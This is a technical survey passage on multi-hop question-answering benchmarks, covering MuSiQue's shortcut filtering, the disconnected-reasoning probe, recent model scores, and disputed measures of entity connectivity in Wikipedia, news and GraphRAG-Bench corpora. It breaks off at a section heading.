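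Adding more steps to a question doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and can guess the last step without the others with probability r. Following all k steps succeeds with probability p^k, which falls as steps are added, while r stays the same. If p is 0.9, following a four-step chain succeeds about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is more accurate. A benchmark rewards multi-hop reasoning only if r is lower than p^k.

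MuSiQue's designers therefore set two conditions for each step. A strong model M should fail to answer it when the answer to an earlier step it depends on is blanked out, and should also fail when it has no text to read:

$$M(q_i^{m_j};\, C) \neq a_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad M(q_i;\, \varnothing) \neq a_i$$

In these formulas, qᵢ is a step, aᵢ is its answer, and the superscript mⱼ means that the answer to the earlier step j is blanked out. For instance, "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" becomes "Who succeeded ___?".

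The team started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets, all based on English Wikipedia. They paired two questions when the answer to one was an entity named in the other. The answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it pairs with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

They then filtered the pairs with Longformer, a language model that can read long texts. They discarded opening questions that it could usually answer without any text. For follow-up questions, they blanked out the linking entity, gave Longformer the right paragraph among nine distractors, and discarded the questions it could still answer. Only 26.5% of follow-ups remained, compared with 74.5% of opening questions. Nearly three quarters of the follow-ups were therefore too easy to answer without the fact that was supposed to lead to them,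 even though each pair looked like a two-hop question.

The surviving pairs link up into longer questions. MuSiQue uses six arrangements:

| Hops | How the steps connect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chain | First President of Namibia → his successor |
| 3 | Chain | Place where Billy Giles died → part of the UK it is in → currency there |
| 3 | Two separate steps lead to the last | Company that McDonaldization is named after, and country Horndean is in → when the company opened there |
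| 4 | Chain | Woman who brought the Louis XVI style to court → her mother → city where the mother died → when Napoleon occupied it |
| 4 | Two separate steps lead to a third, which leads to the last | Aruba's continent, and the country Prazeres is in → that country's former colony on the continent → number of Germans living there |
| 4 | A two-step chain and a separate step lead to the last | Island that Philipsburg is the capital of → its region, and people who captured Malakoff → when they came to the region |

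Crowd workers turned each set of steps into one natural question. They also rejected 8% of the links because the two mentions referred to different things. The final dataset has 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four.

Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, some of which support the answer while the rest are distractors. The team found the distractors by searching with the single-hop questions, minus their intermediate answers, and only among paragraphs that supported other single-hop questions. This made the distractors look much more like the supporting paragraphs. A model that never saw the question scored 66.4 F1 at picking out the supporting paragraphs when the distractors came from Wikipedia at large, and zero when they were chosen this way.

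They also made sure that no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph appeared in both the training and test data. This mattered even more than the filtering. With an ordinary random split, a model that read only one paragraph scored 85.1 F1, apparently because it could memorise so much.

MuSiQue-Full pairs every answerable question with an unanswerable twin. The wording is the same, but the researchers removed every paragraph containing the answer to one of the steps. A model has to recognise which twin it can answer and then answer it. One of the researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45.

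### Same encyclopedia, lower scores for shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA by training models on about 20,000 questions from each. Some models could use all of the input, while others lacked something they should have needed to answer the questions. The table gives the F1 scores for their answers.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
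| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best full model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees the paragraphs but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning, after training on the probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model could get half the possible score without being given the question. This rarely worked on MuSiQue, where a model that read a single paragraph also scored about half as well as on the other two benchmarks.

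The last row is less impressive than it looks because MuSiQue is harder for models in general. The model behind those figures scored 47.3 on MuSiQue when it had all the facts, so disconnected reasoning could still reach 80% of that score. The share is 92% for HotpotQA and 80% for 2WikiMultiHopQA. The comparison is slightly unfair to MuSiQue, since a four-hop question can be split in seven ways, which gives more chances for a lucky answer. Even so, much of the fall from 68.8 to 37.8 probably reflects difficulty rather than better protection against shortcuts.

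The unanswerable twins protect better against shortcuts. When models had to tell the twins apart, the one-paragraph model's F1 fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on the test set, while the best full model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

All three benchmarks use Wikipedia, so the corpus can't explain why shortcuts work so much better on HotpotQA than on MuSiQue. When the team rebuilt MuSiQue without the filter for disconnected pairs, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2, nearly as high as on HotpotQA. The comparison isn't perfect, because a language model worded the questions in the unfiltered version. Still, at least some of the failure that critics attribute to Wikipedia comes from how people choose and write the questions.

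MuSiQue is only a partial defence of Wikipedia as a source of multi-hop questions. Its designers had to discard most of their follow-up questions, and the rest still form short chains between names, places and dates. The filter also let some bad questions through. When the designers reapplied it to the finished validation set, using models trained on MuSiQue itself, 21% of the follow-ups failed.

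The MuSiQue question about Alhandra's birthplace shows another gap, because the footballer's own passage already contains the answer, "Lisbon". The filter tests whether a model can answer the follow-up question without the linking entity, but none of the steps Trivedi and colleagues describe checks whether the first passage contains the final answer.

### What the probe can't distinguish

The probe requires labelled supporting facts, which most private document collections lack. Even benchmark labels can be unreliable. Trivedi and colleagues found HotpotQA's sentence labels too noisy for their sufficiency test, so they used whole paragraphs instead.

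It also detects only one kind of bad reasoning. A model can use both facts and still combine them wrongly, or fail to combine them at all. Bhuiya and colleagues looked for this by asking Llama-2-13B 1,000 HotpotQA questions and then asking the two parts of each question separately. The model got both parts right but the whole question wrong for 25% of the questions. For another 10.7%, it got the whole question right despite getting at least one part wrong. This second group made up about a fifth of its correct answers, compared with close to half for older models trained on HotpotQA.

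A more serious problem with using the probe on current models is that it can't distinguish facts a model recalls from facts it reads in the text. Most language models have learned that the Cold War began in 1947. If a researcher removes that fact from the text, a model can still supply the year from memory, compare it with the dates in the text and choose India. This is two-step reasoning, but the probe counts it as disconnected, which Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge would be unfair.

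Another model might answer "India" by associating the question directly with the answer, with no intermediate step. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes such shortcuts, in which models link the first and last entities in a chain directly. A model that used this shortcut would get the same result on the probe as the one that recalled the year.

The sufficiency test partly avoids this, because the model has to judge the text it was given instead of just producing an answer. But a wrong judgement may come from overconfidence rather than disconnected reasoning. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models with too little information often answer anyway, sometimes correctly, and that giving them retrieved text makes them less likely to decline.

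### MuSiQue in 2026

The best models now score about as well on MuSiQue as people did in 2021. Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero (2026), in *Toryx Stratum*, tested eleven models in October 2026 on 300 MuSiQue questions, with an average of 45 passages per question. The top five scored between 74.5 and 78.6 F1, with Muse Spark 1.3 first, followed by Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. These five matched the correct answer exactly on 58.0% to 67.0% of questions, compared with 31.3% to 49.7% for the other six.

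MuSiQue is also no longer much harder than HotpotQA. The five models averaged about 77 F1 on MuSiQue and about 81 on HotpotQA, whereas the best models' scores on the two benchmarks were 25 points apart in 2021. The studies used different questions and numbers of passages, but this probably explains little of the change.

It is harder to judge reasoning from these scores. The filters removed questions that Longformer could answer by a shortcut, but a much stronger model may have shortcuts that Longformer didn't. Memory is an obvious one. *LastingBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.27 out of 1 on MuSiQue without any passages.

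On the other hand, MuSiQue does seem to require a system to search in steps. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found that a system's retrieved passages contained the needed fact for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. As with Alhandra's birthplace, the question doesn't name the entities in the later hops.

When models are given all the facts and still fail, it is often because they didn't find them in the text. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave small open models 18 documents, two of which contained the evidence for a MuSiQue question. When those two were among the last six documents, telling the model which ones to use raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The hint also means the model doesn't have to process the other 16, which may make the facts easier to combine.

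Their results also suggest that the models were using both documents. Ministral-8B was right 29.7% of the time when both were near the beginning and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in each place, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% midpoint of those two scores. If only one document mattered, and it was equally likely to be in either place, the score should have been close to the midpoint. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if missing either fact makes the answer wrong.

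Combining facts can be difficult even after a system has found them. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) describes a question about the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. An agent had found that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it named Eleanor as the aunt in all five attempts. In a separate run using the paper's own method, the model made a similar mistake while searching, then answered correctly when it saw only the question and the text it had collected. A wrong answer from an agent therefore doesn't show that the underlying model can't combine the facts.

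Nobody seems to have published a full run of the disconnected-reasoning probe on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is that the probe needs a confidence score for each answer, which many commercial models don't provide. Bhuiya and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on the probe's data but removed only the bridging paragraph. *FactCG* (2025) adapts the idea to fact-checking models by deleting one piece of evidence for a claim and checking whether the model still accepts it. Tao and colleagues came closest to running the probe on current models with their deletions, but they didn't combine the answers from the two incomplete texts.

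Other researchers evaluate the individual reasoning steps. *Omanic* (2026) introduces 967 four-hop questions with a checked answer for every step, because a system can reach a correct final answer through a shortcut. It incorrectly describes MuSiQue as lacking such annotations. MuSiQue supplies the question and answer for each step, although most scores don't use them. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) uses language models to grade the reasoning that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and other models write out for MuSiQue questions. This can expose a gap in an explanation, but a model may write a sound explanation for an answer it reached in another way.

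Sánchez and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to a deletion test on MuSiQue. Their system selects up to ten passages and gives them to a 30-billion-parameter model. For 55 of the 300 questions, the system left out at least one supporting passage. The model got only 12.7% of these exactly right, compared with 64.5% when it had every supporting passage. The missing passages may not explain the whole difference, because the 55 questions were probably harder to begin with and the model could decline to answer. But at least for this model, shortcuts and memory rarely made up for a missing fact.

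## How densely facts are connected in Wikipedia, news and specialist texts

MuSiQue gets harder questions out of Wikipedia by filtering them more carefully. Xiang and colleagues instead fault the text itself, arguing that Wikipedia and news articles have low information density and connect their entities too loosely to test whether a system can follow connections.

Density and connection are separate properties. By Xiang and colleagues' figures, HotpotQA's text is much denser than the medical text they offer as an alternative, but less well connected. The connection figures also vary enough with the counting software to reverse the order of the corpora.

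### Where the links come from

Each bridge question in HotpotQA uses two paragraphs that a Wikipedia editor had already connected with a hyperlink. For comparison questions, Yang and colleagues drew the pairs from lists, so the two paragraphs may not be linked.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset built by matching triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to the summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles.

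Two triples that share an entity make a chain, and a template turns the chain into a question. The builders also used 28 logical rules for combining relations. For example, if b is a child of a, and c is a child of b, then c is a grandchild of a, so a question can ask for a relation that neither article states. Other questions compare two things, and some of these require a hop on each side first, such as which of two films has the older director. The dataset has 192,606 questions. In a sample of 100, the team found 8 mismatches between the database and the text.

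Every chain of facts in 2WikiMultiHopQA was already a path in a graph before it was turned into a question. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues think this is partly why HippoRAG, which builds its own graph, does so well on the benchmark.

News articles come with no such graph. Tang and Yang (2024), in *MultiHop-RAG*, created links by looking for names and topics that several articles share:

1. They downloaded English-language articles from late September to late December 2023, a period after the knowledge cutoff of several popular models, and kept those with at least 1,024 tokens.
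2. A language model picked out sentences that state facts or opinions. The team kept only articles whose sentences might share keywords with other articles.
3. GPT-4 rewrote each sentence as a claim that makes sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns, and labelled its main entity and topic.
4. The team grouped two to four claims with the same entity or topic, and GPT-4 wrote a question from each group.
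5. They checked a sample by hand, and GPT-4 checked that each question used all of its evidence.

This produced 2,556 questions about 609 articles, which average 2,046 tokens. Nearly two thirds of the articles are about sports or technology.

| Type | Questions | What it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 816 | Which entity fits descriptions from several articles? | The entity |
| Comparison | 856 | Do the articles agree about something? | Usually yes or no |
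| Temporal | 583 | In what order did things happen, or did reports change? | Yes, no, before or after |
| Null | 301 | Something the articles don't cover | Insufficient information |

These questions were hard for the models of 2023. Tang and Yang cut the articles into chunks of 256 tokens and tried eight embedding models. With the best one and a second model to re-rank the results, the top ten chunks contained 75% of the evidence and the top four contained 66%. GPT-4 answered 56% of questions correctly from the top six chunks, compared with 89% when it was given the right evidence. The 89% excludes the null questions, but most of GPT-4's errors probably came from retrieval. Llama-2-70B answered only 32% correctly even with the right evidence.

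Facts that share only a name are linked more weakly than facts that form a chain. One inference question asks which platform is at the centre of three articles, about AI copies of voices, "reaction" content and the app that young people use most overnight. The answer is YouTube. In a graph, each of these facts would connect directly to YouTube, so a system can reach the answer from any one of them. It never has to use one fact to find another, so Trivedi and colleagues' probe would probably detect this sort of question.

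The YouTube question also names the three publications, as the benchmark's questions generally do. *Multi-Meta-RAG* (2024) uses a language model to extract details such as the news source from the question, then searches only the articles that match. This improved results considerably without a graph of entities.

### Counting entities and relations

To compare corpora, Xiang and colleagues extracted a graph from each one and counted its entities and relations per 1,000 tokens. They also calculated the average degree, which is the mean number of relations attached to an entity. Each relation has two ends, so with E entities and R relations,

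$$\text{average degree} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\deg(i) = \frac{2R}{E}$$

An entity with no relations is isolated. The others form components, which are groups of entities that one can travel between by following relations.

| Corpus | Entities per 1,000 tokens | Relations per 1,000 tokens | Average degree | Entities with any relation | Average component size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraDomain (textbooks) | 170.6 | 73.2 | 0.86 | 40% | 2.71 |
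| MultiHop-RAG (news) | 10.1 | 3.82 | 0.76 | 41% | 2.70 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 39.3 | 12.7 | 0.65 | 41% | 2.11 |
| MuSiQue (Wikipedia) | 21.5 | 6.5 | 0.60 | 39% | 2.33 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (Wikipedia) | 41.9 | 13.4 | 0.64 | 40% | 2.09 |
| GraphRAG-Bench, novels | 19.6 | 20.9 | 2.27 | 66% | 3.99 |
| GraphRAG-Bench, medical | 11.8 | 6.2 | 1.05 | 48% | 3.15 |

The last two rows are Xiang and colleagues' own corpora, made up of old novels and clinical guidelines on cancer.

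Most of the degrees can be calculated from the first two columns. For HotpotQA, 2 × 12.7 / 39.3 = 0.65. For the novels, however, 2 × 20.9 / 19.6 = 2.13, while the reported degree is 2.27. The team may have averaged the degrees of individual novels instead of dividing the totals.

A bigger problem is that Xiang and colleagues' figures for HotpotQA contradict each other. Out of every 100 entities, 41 have at least one relation, 23 at least two, 12 at least three and 6 at least four. Adding these numbers counts an entity with three relations three times, so 100 entities must have at least 82 relation ends between them. But an average degree of 0.65 allows only 65.

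The shares and average degrees are inconsistent in the same way in every row except the novels, probably because they were calculated differently. For example, one may be an average over documents and the other a total. If the shares are right, the average degree is at least 0.82 for HotpotQA and at least 1.16 for the medical corpus. The medical corpus still looks better connected, but the second decimal place means very little.

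### Dense text can be poorly connected

The Wikipedia corpora have more entities and relations per 1,000 tokens than the medical corpus, so the criticism of Wikipedia is wrong if that is what density means. HotpotQA has more than three times as many entities as the medical corpus and about twice as many relations, and even MuSiQue, the least dense of the Wikipedia corpora, has more of both. The criticism fits news better, since MultiHop-RAG has the fewest of both, though it is close to the medical corpus on entities. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless say that their own benchmark has high information density and that HotpotQA, MultiHop-RAG and UltraDomain do not.

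UltraDomain's figures are doubtful because they imply a new entity about every six tokens, which is a lot even for a textbook. Xiang and colleagues mention that the existing corpora contain many redundant entities. An extraction tool that recorded one thing under several names would produce figures like these and make the graph look less connected than the text is.

A corpus can be both sparse and well connected because average degree has the number of entities in its denominator. For a given number of relations, more entities mean a lower average degree. In a novel, the same characters recur throughout, and each appearance can add a relation without adding an entity. An encyclopedia article introduces people, places and dates that may never appear again in the corpus. Clinical guidelines are probably more like novels, because the same drugs and diseases recur in them.

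Much of the difference in average degree comes from isolated entities. Dividing the average degree by the share of entities with any relation gives the average for connected entities, which is about 1.6 for HotpotQA, 2.2 for both the medical corpus and UltraDomain, and 3.4 for the novels. The medical corpus therefore has a higher overall average than UltraDomain's textbooks almost entirely because fewer of its entities are isolated.

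### Why a low degree leaves few paths

A text with 20 entities and 6 relations would have an average degree of 0.6, the same as MuSiQue. Two of the relations could form the chain from Alhandra to Vila Franca de Xira to the Lisbon District, while the other four connect eight entities in separate pairs, such as a singer and a band. The remaining nine entities would be isolated. This text would have only one two-step path, so it could support only one bridge question. A system that starts from the singer could reach the band but no other entity.

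An entity can serve as a bridge between two others only if it has at least two relations, and one with d relations is in the middle of d(d − 1)/2 two-step paths. Xiang and colleagues found that 23% of the entities in HotpotQA have at least two relations, compared with 36% in the medical corpus and 47% in the novels.

The average degree doesn't determine the number of paths, however. Suppose all six relations in the imaginary text involve Portugal. The average degree is still 0.6, but the text now has 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 two-step paths. Most of them are useless because they connect things, such as a river and a footballer, that share only a country. Yang and colleagues avoided countries as bridge entities for much the same reason, and the word "Portuguese" apparently brought East Timor into HippoRAG's results for Alhandra.

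### The threshold at one relation per entity

Xiang and colleagues write that the sparsity of existing corpora "falls far below the threshold of multi-hop reasoning", but they give no number for the threshold there. A well-known threshold in graph theory dates from 1960, when the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that the structure of large random graphs changes at an average degree of 1. Every component is tiny compared with the whole graph until the average degree passes 1, when a single giant component appears.

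To see why, let c be the average degree. Starting from a typical entity, one can reach about c others in one step, c² in two steps and c³ in three. If c is less than 1, these numbers shrink towards zero, and the expected size of the component is

$$1 + c + c^2 + c^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-c}$$

With c = 0.65, this is about 2.9 entities. If c is greater than 1, each step adds more entities than the last until the paths start to overlap.

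In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, the Wikipedia and news corpora all have an average degree below 1, and their own two corpora are above it. Little can be concluded from this, because real text is very different from a random graph. In a random graph with an average degree of 0.65, about 0.4% of entities would have four or more relations, compared with 6% in HotpotQA. In a random graph with the novels' average of 2.27, the giant component would contain about 86% of all entities, but only 66% of the entities in the novels have any relations. In real text, a few popular entities, like Portugal in the imaginary example, have a large share of the relations, and they can hold a large component together even if the average degree is below 1.

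The component sizes don't show whether this happens, because Xiang and colleagues report a geometric mean, which a few large values barely affect. A graph with 999 separate pairs and one component of 1,000 entities has a geometric mean of only 2.01, even though the large component contains a third of the connected entities. HotpotQA's mean of 2.11 could therefore come from either small fragments alone or a graph with a substantial core.

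### One corpus, many graphs

The results also depend on the system that builds the graph. Xiang and colleagues ran five graph-based systems on their novels and medical guidelines and got these average degrees:

| System | Novels | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| HippoRAG | 1.73 | 2.06 |
| LightRAG | 2.10 | 2.58 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 3.19 | 5.50 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 8.75 | 13.31 |

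The medical guidelines are better connected than the novels in the results from all five systems, but much less connected in the corpus comparison. The comparison's figure for the medical corpus, 1.05, is also well below the lowest figure from the five systems.

Connection density varies between systems partly because they count different things as relations. HippoRAG 2 has about 400 connections per 1,000 tokens in the medical corpus, while the corpus comparison gives 6.2 relations per 1,000 tokens. No text states a fact every two or three tokens, so most of HippoRAG 2's connections must be something other than stated facts. The original HippoRAG, for example, also links similar names. On HotpotQA, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report 98,709 triples and up to 171,856 of these extra links. Nodes have an average of 2.40 links with the triples alone and 6.6 with both.

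A fair comparison would use the same system for every corpus and count the same things each time. *Understand Then Memory* (2026) comes close. Its system, CogitoRAG, condenses each passage before extracting a graph from it. The paper lists how many entities and facts CogitoRAG found in Wikipedia-based corpora and in the two corpora from Xiang and colleagues, with separate entity counts for the extraction step and the finished graph. *NodeRAG* (2025) gives counts from a different graph-based system for HotpotQA and the news articles. The degrees below are calculated from these counts using the formula, except for Xiang and colleagues' figures, which are as published.

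| Source of the graph | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | News | Novels | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, corpus comparison | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.27 | 1.05 |
| *NodeRAG* | 1.27 | | | 1.36 | | |
| HippoRAG, triples only for Wikipedia | 2.40 | 2.34 | 2.37 | | 1.73 | 2.06 |
| CogitoRAG, entities in the finished graph | 2.50 | 2.42 | 2.53 | | 1.89 | 2.12 |
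| CogitoRAG, entities from the extraction step | 2.33 | 2.36 | 2.23 | | 3.99 | 3.68 |

In CogitoRAG's finished graphs, the Wikipedia corpora are better connected than the guidelines, and the novels are the least connected, which is the reverse of what the critics claim. Using the entities from the extraction step instead gives the order the critics claim. The choice matters most for the novels, which have 18,705 entities at the extraction step and 39,433 in the finished graph. The extra entities are probably phrases that appear in triples but that the system didn't list as entities at first. Novels may contain many of these because much of what happens in them involves things without names, such as a quarrel or a letter.

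In the HippoRAG row, the Wikipedia graphs also have a higher degree than the other two, but the row combines two studies. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built the Wikipedia graphs, and Xiang and colleagues built the others, possibly with a different language model and a different way of counting repeated links. Such differences could affect the comparison, since changing only the model that extracts HotpotQA's triples shifts its degree between 2.40 and 3.00.

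A higher average degree doesn't mean a better graph. REBEL, an older extraction model, found fewer than half as many triples in HotpotQA as GPT-3.5 did, but its graph has a higher average degree (2.76) because it found proportionally even fewer entities.

Isolated entities probably explain part of the gap between 0.65 and 2.40 for HotpotQA. HippoRAG takes its entities from triples, so nearly every entity should have at least one relation, but in Xiang and colleagues' comparison 59% have none. Leaving those out raises their figure from 0.65 to about 1.6, still well short of 2.40.

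News is slightly denser than HotpotQA in both studies that measured the two. But *NodeRAG* reports about 31 entities per 1,000 tokens for the news articles, three times Xiang and colleagues' figure, so even the low density of news may partly reflect the tool used to extract entities.

### Links that a graph can miss

Each bridge question in HotpotQA comes from two paragraphs connected by a hyperlink, so a path between them existed when the crowd worker wrote the question, regardless of how well connected the average entity is. A graph extracted from the text may still lack that path.

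One question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. A paragraph about Mother Love Bone mentions its frontman, Andrew Wood, and then says "Wood" died only days before the album was due. Another paragraph names Andrew Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer. A person can tell that "Wood" and "Andrew Wood" are the same man. But if an extraction tool records the death under "Wood" and everything else under "Andrew Wood", the graph separates the clue in the question from the person it identifies. HippoRAG's links between similar names are meant to reconnect them.

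Extraction also misses facts. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues hand-wrote 239 triples for 20 MuSiQue documents and compared them with the output of several models. GPT-3.5, their default, found 55% of the hand-written triples. A two-step path needs both of its relations, so if the misses were independent, the model would find both for only about 30% of such paths.

The corpora in these comparisons are also much smaller than Wikipedia, because researchers usually pool only the paragraphs that come with a sample of questions. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had 9,221 passages for HotpotQA, and CogitoRAG's graph covers 9,811, while the full-wiki setting has more than five million. Most of the hyperlinks in a pooled paragraph must lead to articles outside the pool, so an entity with many connections in Wikipedia can look isolated. If Xiang and colleagues measured a pool like this, their low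 figures partly reflect how researchers sample Wikipedia. The sampling is still a weakness of the benchmarks, but a larger pool might fix it without changing the source.

A benchmark could be too easy if its entities have few relations, even when the graph contains the path needed to answer every question. If Alhandra's only relation leads to Vila Franca de Xira, a system that follows relations can't choose the wrong one. If he has twenty, it has to work out which one is relevant to the question. The extra relations would make the question harder, as good distractor paragraphs do. To measure this, researchers would need to count the relations of each entity along a question's path, since an average over the whole corpus includes thousands of entities that no question mentions.

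## Hierarchy, and questions that ask for more than a chain of facts

Average degree counts every relation equally. "Alhandra was born in Vila Franca de Xira" and "leukaemia is a cancer" each add one relation to a graph. Xiang and colleagues think that hierarchical relations, such as the one between leukaemia and cancer, matter especially for graph-based RAG, and that Wikipedia and news articles contain too few of them. They also argue that existing questions require a system to find facts but seldom to reason from them.

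The complaint about the text and the complaint about the questions could each be right without the other. A carefully organised textbook can come with trivial questions, and it is possible to write a hard question about a text with no hierarchy.

### Levels and chains

A hierarchy arranges things so that each one belongs to something larger or more general, as a section belongs to a chapter and a chapter to a book. A chain only requires that each fact leads to the next. The Alhandra question involves both, since the town belongs to a district, but it takes only one step up from one town, so a reader can ignore everything else in the district.

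Other questions depend on how a document is organized into levels. Suppose a medical textbook has a chapter on a family of drugs, with a section on each drug. To list every drug in the family that is unsafe in pregnancy, a system has to check every section. If the chapter opens with a warning about the whole family, the warning applies to each drug, and a system that retrieves only one drug's section will miss the warning unless that section repeats it.

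Xiang and colleagues use "hierarchy" more loosely. They give the step from a symptom to a diagnosis as an example of a "vertical" hierarchy and contrast it with "horizontal" dependencies such as the effect of socio-economic factors on health. But a cough isn't part of lung cancer the way a section is part of a chapter, and it can point to many other diagnoses. Symptom, diagnosis and treatment form a chain with many branches at each step. This chain is harder to follow than the one from Alhandra to Lisbon because a doctor has to weigh several symptoms together, not because it has levels.

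### Finding facts and combining them

Retrieval difficulty is how hard it is to find the facts a question needs, and reasoning difficulty is how hard it is to get from those facts to the answer. The Alhandra question has high retrieval difficulty for plain RAG because the town's passage never mentions the footballer. Its reasoning difficulty is low because anyone who has both passages can answer immediately.

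One example that Xiao and colleagues give from their benchmark lists the layers of a small image-recognition network and asks for the size of the output. A textbook search should easily find the rule that a filter k pixels wide fits into n − k + 1 positions across an image n pixels wide, but the answer is in neither the textbook nor the question and has to be calculated. If the image is 32 pixels square and the network applies six filters, each 5 pixels square, the result is six grids of 28 by 28. If the next layer keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, the grids shrink to 14 by 14, which leaves 14 × 14 × 6 = 1,176 numbers.

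Researchers can separate the two difficulties by giving a model the right passages, as Tang and Yang did with news articles. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,188 questions of one to four hops, built from the introductions of chemistry papers. On average, 13 models answered 34% correctly without any text and 66% with the right passages. On HotpotQA's chemistry questions, the same models' average rose from 49% to 79%.

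About a third of the answers were still wrong when retrieval was perfect, compared with about a fifth for HotpotQA. Flawed questions explain some of these errors. Chemists who reviewed 120 of the questions rated 10% as poor, mostly because more than one answer was valid. But even if the models got every poor question wrong, roughly a quarter of their answers would be wrong for other reasons. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so current models may well do better.

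These chemistry questions are chains with no hierarchy, and accuracy generally fell as the chains got longer. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) also attributes reasoning difficulty to the pattern of links between facts. It describes turning triples back into text twice, once with the original links and once with the links rearranged among the same entities. If the paper is right, a benchmark could make its questions harder to reason about without changing its subject matter.

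### Cancer guidelines and forgotten novels

Xiang and colleagues built their GraphRAG-Bench in six steps:

1. They collected two sets of texts. The medical set consists of treatment guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. The other consists of little-known novels from before the twentieth century.
2. GPT-4.1 converted the texts into a graph of concepts and relations, including the vertical and horizontal kinds.
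3. They took evidence from the graph, using small clusters of triples for simple questions and longer chains for harder ones.
4. A language model wrote questions from the triples, at four levels of difficulty.
5. Language models, with people making the final check, tested whether the text supported the triples and whether the triples supported the answer.
6. GPT-4.1 reworded each question to add background from the passage its evidence came from.

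The result is a set of just over 4,000 questions.

| Task | Example from the novels | Average triples needed, novels | Average triples needed, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | Which region of France is Mont St. Michel in? | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Complex reasoning | How did Hinze's agreement with Felicia relate to the perception of England's rulers? | 2.60 | 3.45 |
| Contextual summary | What does John Curgenven, a Cornish boatman, do for visitors exploring the region? | 3.51 | 5.10 |
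| Creative generation | Retell a scene about Curgenven and King Arthur as a newspaper article | 7.11 | 10.14 |

Xiang and colleagues include the novels as a contrast to the guidelines. They describe the novels as loosely organised, with connections that a reader has to infer, so only half of the benchmark has the explicit hierarchy they find missing from Wikipedia.

The last step may make the questions somewhat easier. Background from the source passage makes a question more like that passage, so plain RAG can find the passage more easily. Jiang and Bansal had warned question writers about a similar problem.

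Xiang and colleagues also sorted the questions in older benchmarks into these levels. They classed 78.2% of HotpotQA as fact retrieval and 97% of UltraDomain as summarising, and found no fact retrieval in MultiHop-RAG. The HotpotQA figure depends on how broadly one defines fact retrieval. By Min and colleagues' results, about 58% of its questions need only one paragraph, even in the setting where shortcuts work best. Xiang and colleagues must therefore be counting at least a fifth of the benchmark as fact retrieval even though those questions need two paragraphs. Many of these would seem to fit their own definition of complex reasoning, which is chaining several facts across documents through logical connections.

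Much of the new benchmark is also fact retrieval, its lowest level. Saouda, Bale and colleagues (2026), who tested their own graph-based system on it in *Structure Over Scale*, report that 53% of the medical questions belong to that level. This is less of a problem than it would be in HotpotQA, because Xiang and colleagues include the level on purpose and report its scores separately.

### Counting the triples

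For complex questions about the novels, Xiang and colleagues told the language model to use at least three triples, preferably ones that weren't next to each other in the graph. They report an average of 2.60 triples, so some questions must use fewer than three.

The average also shows roughly how many questions broke the rule. Let s be the share with fewer than three triples. If all of those had two triples and all the others had exactly three, then

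$$2s + 3(1 - s) = 2.60, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 0.4$$

At least a fifth of the complex questions about novels need fewer than three facts, and the share is probably two fifths or more. The lower figure assumes that each of these questions has only one triple and that no question has more than three. Any question with more than three would push the share up. Some questions may fall short because later checks removed triples without removing the question. The medical average of 3.45 fits the instructions, which also called for three or more pieces of evidence.

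Xiang and colleagues also measure reasoning depth, the number of inference hops between a question's triples. It averages 6.25 for complex questions about the novels. Six steps of inference seem too many for 2.6 facts, so the measure probably includes links between the facts in the graph that a reader who has the facts may not need.

Their instructions also limit how much reasoning a question can require, because the model was not to infer anything that the triples didn't state explicitly, whether for summaries or complex questions. This helps keep the answers correct, but it also rules out much of what Xiang and colleagues found missing from older benchmarks, such as working out why a company failed when no document gives the reason. The creative tasks draw on the most facts, but writing a newspaper article about a Cornish boatman mainly tests coverage and style.

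### Twenty textbooks

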